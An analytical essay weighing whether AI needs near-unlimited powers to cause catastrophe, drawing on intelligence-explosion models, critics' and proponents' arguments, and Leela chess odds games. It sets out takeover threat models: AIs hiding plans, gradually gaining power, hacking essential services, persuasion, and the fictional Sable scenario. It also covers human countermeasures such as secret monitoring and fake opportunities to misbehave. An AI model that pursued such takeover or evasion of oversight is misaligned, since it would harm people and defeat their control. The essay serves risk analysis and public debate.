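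They then compare this threshold with the productivity gains so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, but reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the benefit, so the true gain may be even lower. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

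*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress and reaches a less reassuring result. AI can learn to do more of the tasks in AI research, or it can do the same tasks with less computing power. Many models combine the two into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion needs both kinds of progress. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

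For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1 for an explosion to happen. The estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the efficiency figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49 per cent of the simulations. It happened in none of the fifth with the slowest progress in efficiency and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so an explosion would be less likely if chips for either turned out to be a bottleneck.

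These estimates are so close to the threshold that small measurement errors can put them on the wrong side of it. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether an explosion is under way, because the gains from each round may change later. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

Leading figures at several AI companies have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, saying that they may be close to automating AI research but that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Forecasts differ. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel and published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence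 explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. An early explosion and a wait of more than a decade can both be realistic if the outcome depends on which side of a threshold the feedback loop falls.

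## Does an AI need unlimited powers to be a catastrophic danger?

Many critics treat the limits on intelligence as a reason not to fear it. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. An AI could kill or permanently overpower humanity only if it had something like godlike powers.
2. Godlike powers are impossible, or nobody can define them.
3. AI therefore won't cause that kind of catastrophe.

Physics, chaos and computational complexity all support the second step. But the conclusion also depends on the first, which critics defend much less often.

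In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are many key innovations away from superintelligence, if it is possible at all. He therefore expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His example of mayhem is the summer 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which he blames on reckless experiments by OpenAI. Even if he is right about superintelligence, his forecast follows only if nothing weaker could cause a catastrophe, and he doesn't argue for that. One of his readers replied that large swarms of ordinary AI agents could exploit flaws in banking and communications systems faster than people could repair them.

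### Where the critics' arguments stop

Adams concentrates on the second step. The Pebblebed essay concludes that fears of AI wiping out humanity are "not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures", such as nationalising the industry or banning whole branches of research. Adams also calls p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, a "type error" and not a number. But a catastrophe is an event, and we could tell whether people had lost control of their governments and armies without defining intelligence. Armies lose to better generals even though nobody has a mathematical theory of military talent. Adams's argument about the burden of proof is stronger, since a government that wants to ban a technology should have more than a thought experiment, but it concerns what governments should do, not how large the danger is.

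In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), Fodor accepts that people will probably build superhuman AI, but questions Bostrom's claim that it might go from human level to far beyond it within days or hours, before anyone could respond. Bostrom suggests that the gap between the dullest and the cleverest human may be tiny on the full scale of possible minds. Fodor replies that we can't infer from a small gap that an AI would cross it quickly. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might leap ahead if it suddenly got much more hardware. Fodor thinks the makers of a promising system would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get. In both cases, according to Fodor, Bostrom assumes the rapid progress he is trying to prove.

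Even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would need experiments, factories, energy, staff and legal permits, and Fodor expects the infrastructure to take years or decades. In the discussion below the essay, Fodor adds that all of these obstacles could be overcome. The delay would protect people only if they used the time to notice the danger and act. If people found the AI useful, they might build the factories for it.

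In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman assume that AI will one day far outperform today's humans in many fields, but they doubt that it would win a struggle for control, because people would have AI too. They consider a contest between an AI with long-term goals and people who use AIs with only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company can't be sure that a ten-year strategy works until it has followed it for years.

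Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence helps much less with long-term strategies. The world becomes less predictable the further ahead anyone looks, until simple rules of thumb work as well as elaborate models. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If the engineers are equally good, the first firm can pull ahead only through better leadership, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to have the smallest advantage.

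Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast, accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

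AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation: companies may accept a little less intelligence in exchange for other skills, such as charisma. It agrees that AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but finds no proof that the advantage is close to zero. The Swedish scores also cover only the human range. The example of the two firms leaves out speed. If an AI decides in an hour what a human board discusses for a month, its firm could win without making better decisions.

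Barak and Edelman also expected long-term planning to be hard to teach. Suppose each step of a plan has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, and the AI gets a reward only if it finishes. It will finish 12 per cent of 20-step plans but only about 3 in 100,000 100-step plans, so it will almost never learn what works in the longer ones. In 2022 this kind of training had achieved little outside games. Since then it has helped to produce the reasoning models and agents that write much of the AI companies' code, so long-term planning is less hard to teach than it looked, at least where a computer can check the work along the way.

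### Better than the opponent

People who fear a catastrophe reply that an AI would only have to be sufficiently better than the people trying to stop it, which wouldn't require coming near any ultimate limit. Their definitions leave room for limits. In *Superintelligent* (2016), Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as something that, at each kind of mental task, is either significantly better than all humans or as good as possible. It couldn't beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, because a careful player can always force a draw.

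Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that "merely human-level" AIs could defeat humanity if they came to rival it in numbers and resources. A single large data centre might run more than a million humanlike minds. They could work day and night, and copies of one system might coordinate far better than a million strangers. But people would start with nearly all the land, machinery and weapons, so the AIs would have to use their thinking to gain control of physical resources.

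In 2026, some of the people most worried about extinction began to distinguish two kinds of superintelligence. A *moderate superintelligence* is more capable than any person but not more capable than humanity as a whole. An *overwhelming superintelligence* is so far ahead of humanity that people could compete only by changing themselves radically, for example by enhancing their brains. They think people could build the moderate kind and survive if they were careful, but that nearly everyone would probably die if anyone built the overwhelming kind without getting its goals almost exactly right.

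Moderately capable AI systems could still be dangerous. With enough resources, they might build an overwhelmingly powerful one. Or a large number of them might remain useful while gradually arranging to gain more power. How capable they would need to be depends partly on us, because an AI that could take over a world with poor computer security might fail in a better-protected one. Humanity also seldom acts together, so an AI would face only the people who managed to cooperate.

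In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mostly have in mind an AI far more intelligent than people. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, describes an interview in which Yudkowsky compared people to ants whose anthill is in the way of a skyscraper. Newport objects that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build such a machine.

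An AI far more capable than humans would still not be omnipotent. Yudkowsky and Soares mean their conclusion to hold within physical law, and they discuss technologies that they think an AI could realistically develop. Their book's online supplement lists the objections that the book answers. *Resources for Chapter 6* includes "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" and the objection that a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop. *Resources for Chapter 1* adds the question of whether intelligence has a practical ceiling.

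The book also tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI whose rise involves a global pandemic. "The scenario we describe in Part II isn't a prediction," Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, calling it one of many ways the future could go. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the makers of a video version, explains that Sable has several abilities that today's best models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

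### Playing without a rook

Chess offers a way to measure how large a disadvantage superior skill can overcome. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play at "odds", which means starting without one or more pieces. A program that assumed perfect replies would evaluate most such games as lost. According to a reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, these versions trained against programs that imitate human players, so they could learn where people make mistakes.

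They have improved quickly. In three matches against grandmasters, an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 after giving up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) then reported that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 at the same odds in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, later lost 14–2 to a version playing without a knight and 9.5–4.5 to one playing without a rook. Both of Nakamura's matches were blitz, in which each player has a few minutes per game.

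The table combines figures from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A performance rating is the rating of a player who would be expected to get the same results in normal games.

| Leela's handicap | Time for each human | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 (average rating 2,714) | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |
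| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 strong players (average rating 2,166) | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |
| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Masters and grandmasters, in over 400 games | (no total given) | 2,582 |

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these programs on his home computers, estimates how strong a player must be to break even with them when given extra pieces. In slow games, a strong grandmaster, rated about 2,600, would score 50 per cent with an extra knight. An international master, rated about 2,400, would do so with an extra rook, and an established adult player, rated about 2,000, with two extra knights. In blitz, a player needs to be close to international master level to break even with an extra queen.

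Thinking time made a large difference. In a 60-move game, the humans in Jerusalem had about 24 times as long as the blitz players, while Leela played at blitz speed in both. Leela's performance rating was nearly 600 points lower in the slow games. The comparison is rough because the opponents were very different, but it suggests that an AI would have a much larger advantage in a conflict where people had to decide within minutes than in one where they could confer for weeks.

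Some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once the reader had exchanged more pieces, Leela had so few possible moves that each was easy to check for danger. Masters who beat Leela also tend to simplify the position. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the online results may overstate Leela's strength, because people who start to win regularly move on to harder odds and many players copy its fast pace.

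### How far a conflict resembles a chess game

In chess, both players can see the whole board, neither can change the rules, and there is no luck. In a real conflict, an AI could hide its plans, but people could also monitor it secretly or offer it fake opportunities to misbehave. They could disconnect important systems from the internet, which is rather like exchanging pieces to leave the chess engine Leela fewer moves.

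Leela's odds versions had also played more than a million games by December 2025. An AI can't practise taking over the world that way, and a single failed attempt might expose it. Barak and Edelman point out that a game-playing program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which isn't possible in the real world. An AI could still practise parts of a plan, such as breaking into copies of common software.

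The most important difference is that people in these contests may not use a computer. With an extra rook and advice from an ordinary chess program, even a beginner would beat Leela almost every time. That supports Barak and Edelman's claim that people with AI could compete with an AI opponent. But the beginner would contribute almost nothing to the win. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs used to beat programs alone, and that major contests for such teams seem to have stopped once programs became so strong that the human partner was unnecessary. People who depend on AI for their defence would have to be sure that it was working in their interest, and they might not be able to tell from its advice.

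### Hacking is fast and building is slow

Bottlenecks would slow some kinds of attack much more than others. Breaking into computers needs few physical experiments, because an attacker can try thousands of methods on a copy of the target's software and see at once which work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help, under conditions that favoured the attacker. A well-guarded company would be harder to break into, but such an attack doesn't require unlimited powers.

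Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws first. Barak and Edelman hope AI will help people write far more software with a mathematical proof that it is secure, which would also protect them from human criminals. However, somebody has to install each repair, and a hospital or power station may run old equipment that it can't easily switch off. Slow physical work may therefore delay defenders more than attackers.

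Persuasion falls somewhere in between, because an AI can write to a million people at once but has to wait for them to answer. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and compare the task to talking a dog into giving up a bone. AI Impacts adds that chaos in the brain might stop an AI from testing its arguments on a simulated copy of its victim, though an attacker may need to fool only one person in thousands.

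Physical attacks usually face longer delays. A reader of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* imagined tiny machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds, collect uranium from the sea, and build a million nuclear missiles within about two hours. Another reader replied that seawater contains so little uranium that the bombs would need all the suitable uranium in roughly half the water of the Mediterranean. The first reader then suggested that the AI could threaten the world with deadly viruses instead.

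A virus needs hardly any raw material because it copies itself in its victims. Someone would still have to make and test it in a laboratory, which takes time and may attract attention. An AI could also save years by taking over existing factories and other infrastructure. Fodor's objection about infrastructure is strong against an AI that has to build its own, but much weaker if companies and armies have already put AI in charge of theirs.

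### What each side would have to show

The main arguments for catastrophic risk differ in how much they depend on extreme powers.

| How the catastrophe happens | Does the AI need extreme powers? |
|---|---|
| An AI goes from human level to unstoppable within days | Yes. It would have to improve and develop new technology with almost no waiting |
| An AI controls events through a long and exact chain of small influences | Yes. Chaos makes such a chain unpredictable |
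| A moderate superintelligence builds a much stronger one over months or years | Not at first, but each round of AI research would have to keep making the next one easier |
| People hand over more and more work until AIs control most money, industry and weapons | No |
| An AI, or a group of people using one, disables the computers behind essential services | No |

Anyone defending the first two would have to explain how an AI could get around the waiting and the unpredictability. For the last two, they would have to show that an AI could beat people who also have AI, and that the damage would be catastrophic rather than just serious. A long loss of electricity and water could kill a great many people, but killing everyone or taking permanent control is much harder. Unless people direct the attack, they would also have to explain why an AI would want to harm or replace us, since its abilities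 alone don't give it a reason to.

Critics would have to show that the limits on AI take effect before it becomes capable enough to win a conflict with people. Good evidence would be that monitoring reliably catches AIs that misbehave, that essential services can keep running during an attack, and that physical delays last long enough for people to respond. Showing that a machine can't forecast next month's weather or break every code isn't enough, because some people have conquered large parts of the world without being able to do either.

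Researchers could test some of these claims the way chess players test Leela, by increasing the handicap until the AI stops winning. They could start with an undefended simulated network, then add human defenders, then give the defenders AI tools and more time. If a small team with ordinary tools could reliably stop the best models, the critics' case would be much stronger. If the models kept beating well-equipped teams, the limits on their powers would be little comfort.
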